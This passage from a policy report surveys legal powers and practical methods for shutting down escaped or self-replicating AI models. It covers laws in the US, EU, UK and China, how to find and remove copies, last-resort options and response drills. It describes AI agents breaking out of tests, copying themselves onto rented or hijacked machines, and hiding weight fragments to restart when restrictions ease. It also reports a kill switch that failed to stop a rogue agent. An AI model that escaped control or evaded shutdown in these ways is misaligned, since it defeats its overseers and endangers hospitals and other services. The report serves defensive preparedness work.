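A government lawyer could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent that has reached another company's servers is no longer in one. The lawyer could also point out that OpenAI sells other models large enough to count. But the exclusion extends to "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a company's lawyers could argue over the phrase while the agents kept running. Congress could settle the point by stating that an event stops being a test once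 an agent affects an outside system.

The more serious limit is that the secretary can give the order only to a covered company, which must operate the technology, offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A cloud company that hosts an escaped copy would not normally meet that definition for the model, so the secretary could not use the bill to make it freeze the account. Of the four variants described earlier, the bill works properly only for the breakout.

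CISA would have to make the rules on shutdown capability within 90 days of enactment, but would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build a shutdown mechanism before the standards were available.

### The bill's prospects and its rivals

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January, after which he would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. A Republican president would still have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain for that reason.

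Among the other federal proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to creating an emergency power. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill would let a new federal department order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill goes much further than an emergency power because it would permanently ban superintelligence, so lawmakers who want only the emergency power have little reason to support it.

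*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, and as introduced it would have stopped states from adding new duties in those areas. One of its two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. A federal law that displaced California's rules without creating its own emergency power could leave nobody able to order a shutdown.

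### California's recommendations

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the recommendations on 18 November.

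Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces his announcement. Companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state would gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not specify who would give the order or what would count as an emergency.

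The order would be a last resort. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could use it when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This leaves the first decision to the people who understand the system, but legislators would have to define what counts as a refusal. If a company could avoid refusing by promising an answer the next day, there would be enough time to copy a frontier model's weights out ten times on a fast connection. A rule that treats an hour's silence as a refusal would close that gap.

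The recommendations would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is one clear advantage over the federal House bill. The bill provides for inspections after a shutdown order, when it is too late to discover that the shutdown mechanism doesn't work.

None of this is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. In the meantime, the governor could proclaim a state of emergency and gain wide general powers, but nobody appears to have tested those powers against an AI developer.

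### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission holds the strongest power in force. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

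Before it makes such a request, the Commission can ask for documents, evaluate the model itself and hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It doesn't have to take every step, but each one protects the company against a hasty decision. Officials who expect a court challenge will want to take them all. This process suits a model that has become too dangerous to sell, but an escape may leave only a few hours for a decision, and the Act sets no emergency timetable.

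A withdrawal under Article 93 of the EU AI Act also affects only sales in Europe, and the developer could comply fully while the same model kept running in Virginia. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission would have difficulty using Article 93 if a model escaped during an internal test.

If a copy is running in a European data centre, NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, may help more. It allows national authorities to give cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident, with a deadline for carrying them out. The authority responsible for a cloud company is usually in the country where the company has its main EU establishment, so a copy in a Frankfurt data centre might be a matter for officials in Dublin. A planner should find out beforehand which authority is responsible.

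### The United Kingdom

The British government came closest to naming a leader. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he also asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. According to the Associated Press (2026), Burnham told MPs that AISI believes, but is not certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

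The committee gives ministers a place to make decisions but no power over developers, and AISI doesn't have that power either. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating models. He also wants to use Britain's year leading the G20 to get other countries to accept several principles, one of which is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

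In an emergency, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property, if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate. The Act's definition of an emergency includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for example by disrupting supplies of energy or money, communications or health services. An escaped model that was attacking hospitals would clearly qualify, but a single copy that was running on a rented server and had not yet caused damage might not, even though a shutdown would do the most good at that stage.

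The Act places tighter limits on the use of its powers than the American bill does. Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so officials would be using them for the first time. The powers also do not extend abroad, where most frontier models run.

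The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government says it will pass, would bring data centres under British cybersecurity rules. As introduced in 2025, it would also let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Such a direction could become the quickest lawful way to shut down a copy of the model in a British data centre.

### China

China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI among the risks that officials must watch. The emergency system reaches every level of government, but the general plan doesn't specify what an engineer or a local official should do about an escaped model. Such instructions normally appear in more specific plans. The 2017 plan for cybersecurity incidents, for instance, has four grades of seriousness and assigns responsibilities for each. A plan for AI could copy this structure, with grades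 based on where copies of the model are running.

Chinese regulators can already order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The 2023 rules that give them this power cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company uses only internally. For an internal model, the authorities would probably use the general law on emergencies, which allows them to control equipment and electricity in a particular area during some kinds of incident. They could then cut off a data centre without first deciding whether an AI rule applied.

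### What RAND recommended

The RAND report by Somani and colleagues covers loss of control in the order an emergency would unfold, from detection through escalation to containment. For each stage, it identifies what is missing and recommends who should provide it.

Governments should agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They should share information, track computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who raise concerns. The report recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

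The recommendation to track computing resources matters most for a shutdown order, because an official can't order a data centre to stop without knowing which one is running the copy. The recommendations leave open who should be able to give that order, and they date from July 2025, a year before the incidents that led legislators to consider it. The researchers based them on gaps they found in existing preparations. Those gaps are good evidence that governments were unready, but weaker evidence that any particular measure would work.

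### The dispute over emergency powers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the best-known case against the federal bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He is probably right, because the secretary must consult two other officials and will rarely decide before an agent in the Palisade tests could set up a new copy.

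But an order can be useful after the first hour. A company may refuse to stop, or it may stop and then restart before anyone has found the cause. Several companies may share a weakness that only the government knows about. An order not to restart can be effective even if the government issues it the next morning, so preventing early restarts may be the more valuable use of the power.

It is fair to criticize the triggers, because under the House bill a model that pursues any unintended goal can count as out of control. Many of the tens of thousands of agent incidents that developers are investigating probably qualify. The secretary would have to choose among them, so she would have wide discretion and companies would have little idea what to expect. Legislators could instead tie the power to facts that engineers can check, as the sample tiers do.

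Court review of a shutdown order is hard to time. If a judge suspends the order while she studies the case, copies of the model might spread. If she leaves it in force and rules a month later, the company may already have lost its customers. An automatic expiry date would solve much of this problem. Suppose a needless shutdown costs those affected a total of $50 million a day, an invented figure. An order that lapses after three days unless a judge extends it would cost them at most $150 million, while one that lasted 18 days, as the June export controls did, would cost $900 million. Officials seeking an extension would also have to show a judge their evidence by the third day, when they should have more of it than when they issued the order.

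Thierer expects officials to use the power to order a shutdown "in the wrong ways", and the June directive shows why companies might agree. The government gave few reasons, then chose which organisations could have the model back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government "picking the customers". But the government did this without a kill switch law, under an export statute that largely exempts the department's decisions from ordinary judicial review. That export power would remain whether or not the House bill passes. The bill would at least provide for an appeal and a report to Congress, though it sets no deadline for the report.

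Officials can also misuse a shutdown power by failing to use it. The secretary of Homeland Security answers to the president, and Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An official in that position may hesitate to shut down a leading American company even when the evidence is good. Letting states or an independent body order shutdowns as well would reduce this risk but lead to more needless orders.

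A sudden shutdown could badly disrupt services that depend on a model. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had almost no warning, and a hospital in that position might lose a tool that its staff used every hour. The House bill directs the secretary to consider damage to critical infrastructure when she writes the rules, and it allows switching to a backup or an older model if a sound one is ready. Developers could keep a list of customers who can't safely lose service, and regulators could check it in advance so that they can spare those customers where possible.

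Nobody has shown that these mechanisms would work under pressure. Thierer warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies satisfy the regulator and then stop improving. Requiring documents would encourage this. Developers would find a rule much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone if they had to switch off a working model in front of an inspector and publish how long it took.

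## Responding when copies run on other people's computers

Even after a developer switches off every server it owns, a copy of its model could keep running on a rented machine in another country. The developer has no authorized access to that machine, and breaking in to delete the copy would be a crime in most places, so other people have to carry out most of the rest of the response.

| Task | Who must cooperate | What slows it |
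|---|---|---|
| Locate the copies | Cloud companies, network operators, victims | Each sees only its own part, and privacy law limits what it may share |
| Stop them | Whoever owns or hosts each machine | Checking that the request is genuine; hosts that don't answer |
| Cancel stolen credentials and accounts | Banks, email and cloud companies, the logins' rightful owners | Owners who don't know about the theft; new accounts that replace the old |
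| Patch the systems they use | Software makers, then every owner | Testing the patch; machines that nobody looks after |
| Protect critical services | Hospitals, banks, power companies | Disconnecting a service can interrupt it |

### Finding the copies

In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues give an initial list of emergency shutdown measures, which includes tracking down copies. Responders might trace a copy through its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. In the optimistic case, the copies run in a few data centres that are easy to find. In the pessimistic case, they run on personal computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), and finding them could be "effectively impossible".

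The appendix also suggests looking for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's text. These may not help much with an escaped copy, because the software that runs a model usually adds the watermark, and the copy may be running on different software.

A developer can give hosts a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file, so they can check for a match without receiving the model. But compressing the file or training the model slightly further changes the fingerprint completely. Hosts also don't normally search their customers' disks, which may be encrypted.

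Responders therefore also need signs that don't depend on the file. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes combining traces left by an agent's infrastructure, such as spending on computing power, with evidence from the agent's output and from where it is running. The paper calls these traces largely unexplored and offers the combination as a hypothesis, so responders shouldn't rely on this method yet.

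Victims can sometimes help trace an agent, also. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which the owner of a system that an agent is probing sends back text containing a hidden marker. If a company hosts the agent's model, the marker should pass through that company's servers, where it could lead to the customer's account. The method suits a breakout better than a full escape, because a copy that runs on its own weights sends nothing through the developer's servers.

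### Stopping copies and cutting off their supplies

A large cloud company can suspend an account in minutes, but deciding to do so may take much longer, because a stranger's email demanding that it cut off a paying customer looks like a common kind of fraud. Developers should agree in advance with the main providers on a contact who answers at any hour, a way to prove a request is genuine, and who pays if a request is mistaken.

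Small hosting companies will have no prior agreement with responders, and a few attract customers by ignoring complaints. Responders can ask the network companies that connect such a host to the internet to stop carrying its traffic, though this also cuts off the host's innocent customers.

The developer should ask the host to freeze the machine and let investigators copy the evidence before deleting anything, the same order recommended for the developer's own machines.

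Ideally, responders would have every host stop its copies at the same moment, so that no copy gets a warning. Whether there is time to arrange this depends on how many copies are running and how fast they are multiplying. If 20 copies are doubling every three days, a day's delay adds about 5. With 2,000 copies growing at the same rate, it adds about 520, and responders should have each copy stopped as soon as they find it.

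Identity checks would make some copies easier to cut off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes proposals for cloud companies to verify large customers, as banks do, and to keep records that regulators can inspect. The proposals are meant to cover the training of frontier models, and the checks would apply only above a threshold of computing power. A small copy that needs a single chip would probably fall below it.

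Barnett and colleagues would extend such checks, or proof that the customer is human, to financial services and freelance work sites where a copy might earn money. They also suggest publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems. Such campaigns could help because a copy that can't pass an identity check may try to persuade a person to rent a server for it.

Cancelling one credential can stop many copies if they share it. If 40 copies run on servers paid for with the same stolen card, the bank can end their funding by cancelling the card, although a host that bills monthly may keep them running until the next payment fails. This doesn't stop copies on hijacked machines, because they don't pay for hosting.

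The same limit applies to a broader proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which would require an agent to present a credential showing its authority whenever it dealt with a participating service, for example to buy computing power or sell its work. The scheme would not stop an agent from breaking into a device and using its processor. It would protect more people as more agents were registered. *Law at the Speed of AI* also notes that no legal person is responsible for a replicating agent. Responders who need a court order will therefore usually have to seek it against a host or another company.

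Patching and protection matter most for copies that spread by breaking into computers. A software maker can issue a patch within days, but it can't make the owner of an old television box install it. A hospital can disconnect from outside networks and use paper for a while if staff have practised. For financial markets, power grids and supply chains, Barnett and colleagues recommend circuit breakers, which automatically stop a failure in one part from spreading. Gruetzemacher adds that if a circuit breaker itself fails, it should leave systems disconnected. That default is safer for a trading platform than for equipment that keeps a patient alive.

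### How fast removal has to be

Suppose that copies double every three days. This rate is invented. In one day, their number grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. If responders remove a fraction r of all copies each day, the daily change is

2^(1/3) × (1 − r).

The number falls only when this is below 1, which means that r must exceed 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. For copies that double every T days, the condition is

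r > 1 − 2^(−1/T).

Small differences around this threshold have large effects. The table starts with 1,000 copies that double every three days.

| Share removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 million |
| 15% | 7,800 |
| 21% | 870 |
| 25% | 180 |
| 30% | 23 |

If the copies doubled every day, responders would have to remove half of them daily to keep the number from growing. At the upper-limit doubling time of 53 minutes in Palisade's simulator, they would have to remove 54% every hour, which is too fast for any process that relies on emails between companies.

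Speed also matters because a response team can take down only a fixed number of copies a day, however many exist. If the copies double every three days, a team that can take down 50 a day will eliminate them all only if it starts when there are fewer than about 240. A single copy multiplies to that number in about 24 days, so a team that starts in the third week can finish the job, but the same team starting a week later falls further behind every day.

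The formula includes all copies, even undiscovered ones. If responders can see only half of the copies, they must remove 41% of the visible ones each day. If they can see only one in five, they cannot remove copies fast enough even if they remove every one they see. A plan should therefore estimate how many copies remain undiscovered, for instance by checking how many of today's finds were already on yesterday's list.

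Real growth won't be steady either, because it slows when vulnerable machines run short and can speed up if copies learn from one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an experiment in which each generation of a model left notes for the next. Later generations got a model running on new hardware 61% to 84% of the time, up from 45%.

Removal usually gets harder over time because responders take down the easiest copies first. An owner who wipes a machine without patching it may have another copy within days. If responders stopped removing copies when 23 were left, those would become 1,000 again in about 16 days.

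If patching slowed the spread so that the number of copies doubled every six days instead of every three, the required daily removal rate would fall from 21% to 11%, which a small team might manage.

### What the Conficker campaign achieved

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008 and reached millions of them, although a month earlier Microsoft had issued a patch for the weakness it exploited. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 internet domain names and checked them for instructions, so the worm's author could take control by registering just one of them.

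Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its list of domain names. Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names then formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the names before the worm's author could use them. In March 2009, a new version raised the list to 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national domains. The group had to persuade registries around the world to cooperate within weeks, and largely succeeded.

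In its 2011 review, the group counted this as its main success, since it kept the worm's author from controlling most of the botnet. The group said its main failure was not cleaning the infected machines. In 2015, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology reported that nearly a million machines still carried the worm after six years. They found no visible effect from the centres that several countries had set up to help people clean their computers.

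Estimates of Conficker's peak vary widely. If it was 6 million machines, the decline to 1 million over six years was a net fall of about 0.08% a day. This shows that a successful blockade can leave most of the clean-up undone. Faster removal may still be possible in other cases, since Conficker was doing little by then and few owners had a reason to act.

The same blockade would achieve less against an AI model. Machines infected with Conficker needed instructions from outside, but a copy of a model that has its own weights can keep working without them. Researchers could also calculate which domain names Conficker would use the next day, because every copy ran the same fixed code. Copies of a model could each choose a different way to communicate, and switch to another if it stopped working.

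The Conficker worm could run unnoticed on almost any office computer, but a frontier model cannot, so ten cooperative cloud companies might find most of the model's copies. Copies of a small model on household devices would be much more like Conficker, with owners who never learn that anything is wrong.

### Cutting networks and denying computing power

If takedowns can't keep up, authorities could act on whole sections of infrastructure. Gruetzemacher proposes dividing networks so that traffic can't pass between their parts (network segmentation) and shutting down particular clusters of chips or whole cloud regions (denial of computing power). Both measures stop copies that nobody has individually identified, but they also cut off service to every legitimate customer in the same section.

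He acknowledges a serious weakness in the measures, which is that they assume the copies depend on infrastructure the authorities can control. A capable system may have moved to consumer devices before the authorities act. Segmentation would therefore work best early, when there is the least evidence to justify such a drastic step.

Gruetzemacher would set the threshold for each class of measure at roughly the damage the measure itself would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but responders who wait for the harm to reach that threshold are weighing the measure against past damage. If total damage doubles every three days, an incident that has already cost $1 billion will cost another $1 billion within three days. Responders should compare the cost of a shutdown with the future loss it would prevent, as in the alarm calculation.

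Restoring the network is risky too. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a system hides pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that reassembles them when the news suggests restrictions are easing. He recommends bringing data centres back in a diagnostic "safe mode". Replacing the equipment would give more certainty, but he doubts anyone would pay for that unless the incident had been close to existential.

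Resilience in his framework has two parts. The first keeps containment physically possible, for example by giving power stations manual shutdown controls that no software can override, and by building robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their authorisation. The second reduces the harm from containment by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Leaders are more likely to approve a shutdown in time if they know people will still have food.

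Gruetzemacher calls these investments politically tractable, but he also reports that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. The investments would also be useful for threats other than AI, since a country that can manage for a week without its networks is better prepared for a solar storm or a war.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers what worldwide action the United States could take, alone and at short notice, against a rogue AI that threatens catastrophe and has spread around the globe or is about to. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but notes that these would probably be better whenever responders know where the target is.

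The first option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. One version, "digital vermin", would multiply across machines and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. The other, a "hunter/killer" AI, would find the rogue system on each machine and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools relatively more likely to work than his other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But tight human control might cause the hunter/killer to lose to a less constrained opponent, and without that control it could become a second emergency.

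Gruetzemacher would use these tools to remove copies after authorities have contained them, because the tools don't immediately cut a system off from power, chips or networks. The two proposals are hard to combine fully, because a hunter needs a working network to reach infected machines, so the authorities would have to reconnect at least part of what they had cut off.

The second option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer looked at three ways of doing it:

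- Disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, and most of these are probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the servers at the top of the domain name system looks more feasible, since 9 of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could store numerical addresses and carry on.
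- Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would remain.

All three would probably produce a partial shutdown at best. They would slow the rogue system's spread and coordination but would not remove any copies, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet. They would also harm finance, public safety, industrial control systems and the armed forces.

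Electromagnetic pulse is the most extreme option. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, and the resulting pulse would induce damaging voltages in electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, nobody can predict how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings.

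The electromagnetic pulse could wreck power grids that people need to survive and to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might see the launches as a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

His analysis sets out the assumptions behind each option and judges how plausible they are. It contains no experiments, and some of the questions would be impractical to test. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the paper and builds on it, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Barnett and colleagues also list pulse weapons, along with shutting down parts of the power grid and widespread cyber weapons, and say it is unclear whether any of these could stop a system that had spread to personal computers.

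For planners, Vermeer's most practical conclusion is that countries could replace these unilateral options with local shutdowns if they arranged the cooperation beforehand.

### When copies cross a border

Gruetzemacher writes that no country could manage a widely distributed incident alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. Even one copy abroad can raise this problem. If a developer in California finds a copy on a server in Shenzhen, it can email the hosting company, but only a government can explain to the Chinese authorities what the copy is and ask them to act.

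The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such messages. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

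In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. The leaders were likely to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

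Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. A planner should treat it as an agreement in principle and keep using other contacts, such as the national computer emergency teams.

An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what would count as an incident and who would be the contact on each side. The international escalation criteria described earlier offer a workable answer to the first question, since they treat either stolen weights or a loss of control as enough. The second question is harder for the United States because no single agency would clearly lead the response. The developer knows the most about the model but can't speak for the country.

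Each country could name two people, a technical contact and a political contact. The technical contact would have standing permission to share fingerprints and network addresses without asking a minister. The political contact would have direct access to the head of government and the authority to say that the country is not carrying out an attack. The United Nations' directory of national contacts for cyber incidents already separates diplomatic from technical contacts.

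The political message may not be believed, since a government that had launched a cyberattack could also blame a runaway model. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the Straits Times, finds it unclear how either side could reassure the other if agents reached sensitive infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises on a global cyberattack by rogue agents, in which attribution was a key need in shaping the international response. Evidence that the other side can check will help more than assurances. For example, the government sending the message could hand over logs showing that the same agents had attacked its own companies.

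When Washington asks a rival government to freeze a copy, that government learns where to find the weights of a frontier model and may keep them, a risk that domestic takedowns don't carry. Washington might delay the request while officials argued about this risk, leaving the copy running. The two governments should agree beforehand whether the host government will delete the weights and what proof it will give, even though neither can fully verify that the other has kept no copy.

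### Weights that nobody can recall

A takedown can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Barnett and colleagues write that once weights reach the public or malicious people, preventing their use becomes very challenging, and that authorities could avoid this by preventing such models from being trained. This is a strong argument for prevention, but it doesn't help responders once a model is on a file-sharing site.

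A plan should specify when responders switch from removing copies to limiting what the copies can do. While responders can list the likely copies, they should try to remove all of them. Once anyone can download the weights, the 21% calculation no longer applies, because a new copy can start anywhere at any time without an existing one having to spread. Responders should then concentrate on limiting what the copies can do.

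Major hosting sites can take down copies of the model, which won't stop a determined criminal but will keep many casual users from finding it. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which leaves far fewer places to run a model that needs at least 14 data-centre chips. The developer can tell software makers which weaknesses the model is good at finding, and give hospitals, banks and power companies early access to tools that find those weaknesses before attackers do.

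Even a short delay can be valuable. If the developer reports the theft on the first day and the file becomes public three weeks later, defenders have three weeks to patch.

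## Testing the plan in exercises and in the incidents of 2026

A developer can report stolen weights on the first day only if somebody notices the theft that day, recognises it and knows whom to call. A written plan assumes all of this, and a company learns whether those assumptions hold through an exercise or a real incident. The exercises so far have produced few public results, far fewer than the incidents of 2026.

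### Tabletop exercises and live drills

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident. A facilitator reads out a message, such as a cloud company's report of a suspicious account, and the participants explain what they would do. Half an hour later she adds a complication, perhaps that the head of security is on a plane. The exercise is inexpensive and safe, and it exposes disagreements well. If the security team and the safety team each assume that the other leads, this will probably come out in the first hour.

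A tabletop exercise can't show whether the steps in a plan work. A participant can say "We revoke the agents' credentials" in a few seconds, even if nobody has a list of the credentials and revoking them would take a day. To find such problems, the company needs a live drill, such as the stand-down drill described earlier, in which staff actually stop agents that are running. Tom's Hardware mentions a start-up that had to pause its tests after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent, a fault that a tabletop discussion would not have revealed.

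Live drills interrupt work, so companies limit them to systems they can do without for a while. Drills also make a company look better prepared than it is if staff know the date and keep their phones close. An unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday gives a more accurate picture of how staff would respond.

In any exercise or real incident, the company should record five times.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
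|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first evidence enters a log | A person or a program recognises a possible incident |
| Time to identify the source | Recognition | Responders know which model and which agents are involved |
| Time to decide | Recognition | Somebody with authority gives an order |
| Time to contain | The order | Somebody has checked that the agents have stopped and lost their access |
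| Time to notify | Recognition | A person at the affected organisation has read the notice |

The last clock stops when somebody reads the notice, because sending an email may achieve nothing, as in the Medicare case. A tabletop exercise can roughly measure the time to decide. Measuring the other four times requires a live drill, with planted evidence for the staff to find.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a plan will work. If a company meets its time limit in five drills out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning used to work out how many clean runs a restart would need. To be 95% confident of failing less than one time in ten, it would need 29 successes in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly drills. Companies should therefore practise the small parts of the plan often. Calling an officer at night or revoking one test key takes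 minutes, and a team could do it every week.

### The exercises that CISA and RAND have run

In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first joint exercise with companies on AI security incidents. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a cybersecurity incident that involved an AI-enabled system. They practised sharing information and working together.

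SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* gives the exercise's definition of an incident, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and of other systems that depend on it. This mainly describes an AI system under attack, so planners can learn little from the exercise about an AI system that starts an attack. Participants did conclude that AI incidents would need a different playbook from a typical hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The public accounts describe the aims and quote the organisers' praise, but give no response times or list of what went wrong.

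CISA planned a second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that already used AI. It held the exercise in San Francisco in September 2024 and published the playbook in January 2025. The playbook, described in the section on reporting, is the main public product of both exercises. It helps organisations decide what information to share and with whom, but it doesn't show how quickly the participants acted.

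RAND's games deal with larger emergencies. The 2025 Robot Insurgency games by Smith and colleagues, about a cyberattack by rogue agents, come closest to simulating an escaped model. *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026), by Arnold, Smith and colleagues, describes a later series on a different subject, with seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers. They played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security.

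In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, first with an information campaign and then with physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify who was responsible quickly enough to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They also found that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without a clear line of communication to federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. The researchers recommend structured playbooks for incident response and faster ways to identify who is behind an attack.

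Both series point to slow attribution as a problem, which is plausible. But the designers chose how ambiguous to make the evidence, so the games can't show how often real cases will be that ambiguous. They also can't show how long a real response would take, because a two-hour game compresses days or weeks of events.

### The companies' own rehearsals

The company exercises that Axios reported on 9 October 2026 partly address a separate problem, the political reaction to a catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reproduces the Axios report, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for "a public and political revolt" after such an event. Much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. The executives expect no regulation to pass at present, but they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to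 afterwards.

As reported, the exercises concern public and political fallout at least as much as containment. Rehearsing how to explain an emergency to Congress will help a company do it better, but it doesn't show whether the engineer on duty can close the network. OpenAI describes its exercises more broadly, saying that teams work through a range of scenarios, some of which may involve containment. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company appears to have published a scenario, a response time or a fault that an exercise uncovered.

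Sean Lawson, who writes about technology and security policy, thinks outsiders should be suspicious of disaster scenarios in general. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he argues that AI executives have adopted a script that cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News media then treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is real.

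The history Lawson recounts gives his argument some weight. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, drew 100 million American viewers, and in the early 1990s RAND used its title as the name of a planning method. RAND's recent AI games descend from that method. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson writes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He also thinks such scenarios can work as marketing aimed at members of Congress.

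Lawson accepts that contingency planning is necessary and that some researchers have made wargames more rigorous, so his criticism is narrower than his title suggests. It applies most strongly to an exercise that mainly produces a story for legislators, because no result could embarrass the company that ran it. It also gives readers a reason to discount the insiders who told Axios to expect a major event within six to twelve months, as some security professionals already do. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called Anthropic's warning of an internet-wide swarm "far-fetched".

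The criticism has much less force against a drill that measures how long it takes to stop 500 agents, because the result can show that the response is too slow. And by October, agents had broken out of a test in a real incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face, from intrusion to shutdown
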